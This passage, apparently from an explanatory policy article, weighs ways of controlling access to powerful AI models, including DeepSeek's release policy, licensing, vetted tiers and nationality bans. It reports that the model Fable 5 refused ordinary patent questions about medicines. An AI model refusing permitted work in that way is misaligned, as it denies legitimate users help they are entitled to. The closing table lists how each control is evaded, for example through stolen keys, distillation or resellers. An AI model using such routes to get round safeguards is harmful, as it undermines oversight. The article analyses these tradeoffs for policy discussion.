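The policy is a clear improvement on DeepSeek's record. The company appeared to have done no safety testing before releasing its v3.2 model in December 2025, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*. Other Chinese developers had done little better. Nine leading Chinese companies had published safety results for only about 31 of 857 models (3.6%), according to a count cited in Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*.

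A weakness is that the levels depend on what other companies release. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 50 on a hacking test, the best hosted model scores 75, and DeepSeek has a model that scores 60. That model is at L2. If a rival then publishes an open-weight model that scores 65, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 and no longer needs the committee's approval, although it is as dangerous as before. DeepSeek could reasonably reply that publishing it would now add little risk, but if every developer reasons this way, the least cautious one determines what the others are willing to publish.

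The red lines are supposed to be firmer, but outsiders will find them hard to check. They rest mainly on expert judgement rather than fixed numbers, and DeepSeek hasn't promised to publish its full analysis for the most capable models. 刘 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that the ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from teams including management, safety, legal, product and operations, with outside experts invited when necessary. DeepSeek also requires the teams that test models to be independent of those that release them. Even so, 刘 doubts that companies will always honour voluntary promises that conflict with their commercial interests. DeepSeek has not yet named a model it will hold back.

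### Licences before release

A government could turn such conditions into law by requiring developers to get a licence before they release a sufficiently capable model. This could block a dangerous model before anyone downloads it, which no control on users can do. It would not cover foreign developers, thieves or models that states train in secret.

Such a law needs to define clearly what counts as a failure. Anthropic argued during the suspension that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to justify recalling a model, nobody could release new ones. It said governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and technically grounded.

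The first release of GPT-5.6 Sol met few of those conditions. The list of approved organisations was secret, and nobody could apply to join it. OpenAI accepted the arrangement but said it should not become "the long-term default". The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz objected to "ad hoc opaque politicized decisions" about who gets the best models.

### What the controls cost

Overcautious filters block legitimate work. Steptoe's commentator found that Fable 5 refused ordinary patent questions because the patents covered medicines, and that it seemed even more restrictive after its return. A lawyer can use another model, but a hospital's security team may have less time to find one during an attack, which is why Hugging Face recommends having a capable model ready in advance.

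Monitoring also reduces users' privacy. Anthropic requires customers of Fable 5 to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks, and it admits that this hurts its business. A provider needs records to recognise a harmful project that someone has split into innocent-looking requests, but keeping them means holding material that a thief might want, including confidential data from law firms, companies and hospitals, and copies of passports if it checks identities.

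Exclusion by nationality is unfair to many people and poorly targeted. The Fable 5 order covered roughly 95% of the world's population, including citizens of close American allies, but no American criminals. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, predicted that the order would push Chinese-born researchers at American laboratories to return to China with their knowledge. If he is right, the order could help spread the American technology it was meant to protect.

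Whoever runs the controls also gains power over everyone who depends on the models. A company can favour its business partners when it chooses trusted users, and a government can punish a company it dislikes. Published criteria, a right of appeal and outside review would reduce these dangers but slow decisions.

Cutting off access suddenly may weaken access controls. Businesses that had built Fable 5 into their products lost it overnight on 12 June. Some may now prefer an open-weight model because nobody can switch it off, even though nobody can monitor it.

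### Which control hinders whom

None of these controls reliably restrains the developer's own government.

| Control | Whom it mainly hinders | What it stops or delays | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Amateurs and lone criminals | Opening new accounts after a ban | False identities, stolen keys, resellers |
| Vetted tiers | Everyone outside the approved organisations | Use of the most dangerous hosted abilities | A stolen login, a dishonest insider, an equally capable public model |
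| Staged release | Attackers waiting for a new model | Wide access, while defenders make repairs | Stages too short for defenders to use; published weights can't go back a stage |
| Withheld weights | Everyone unable to steal or imitate the model | Tampering and unmonitored use | Theft, distillation, a rival's open release |
| A developer's conditions for publishing weights | People who rely on downloaded models | Publication of the riskiest models | Insiders misjudge the risk, or another developer publishes first |
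| Licences before release | Developers under that government's law | Release of models that fail its tests | Foreign and secret models, political favouritism |
| Bans by nationality | Foreign customers, honest or not | Direct use of a hosted model | Borrowed accounts, domestic offenders, foreign models |
| Export controls on chips and computing power | Rival developers and foreign armies | Training new models and running many copies | Smuggling, remote rental, more efficient training |
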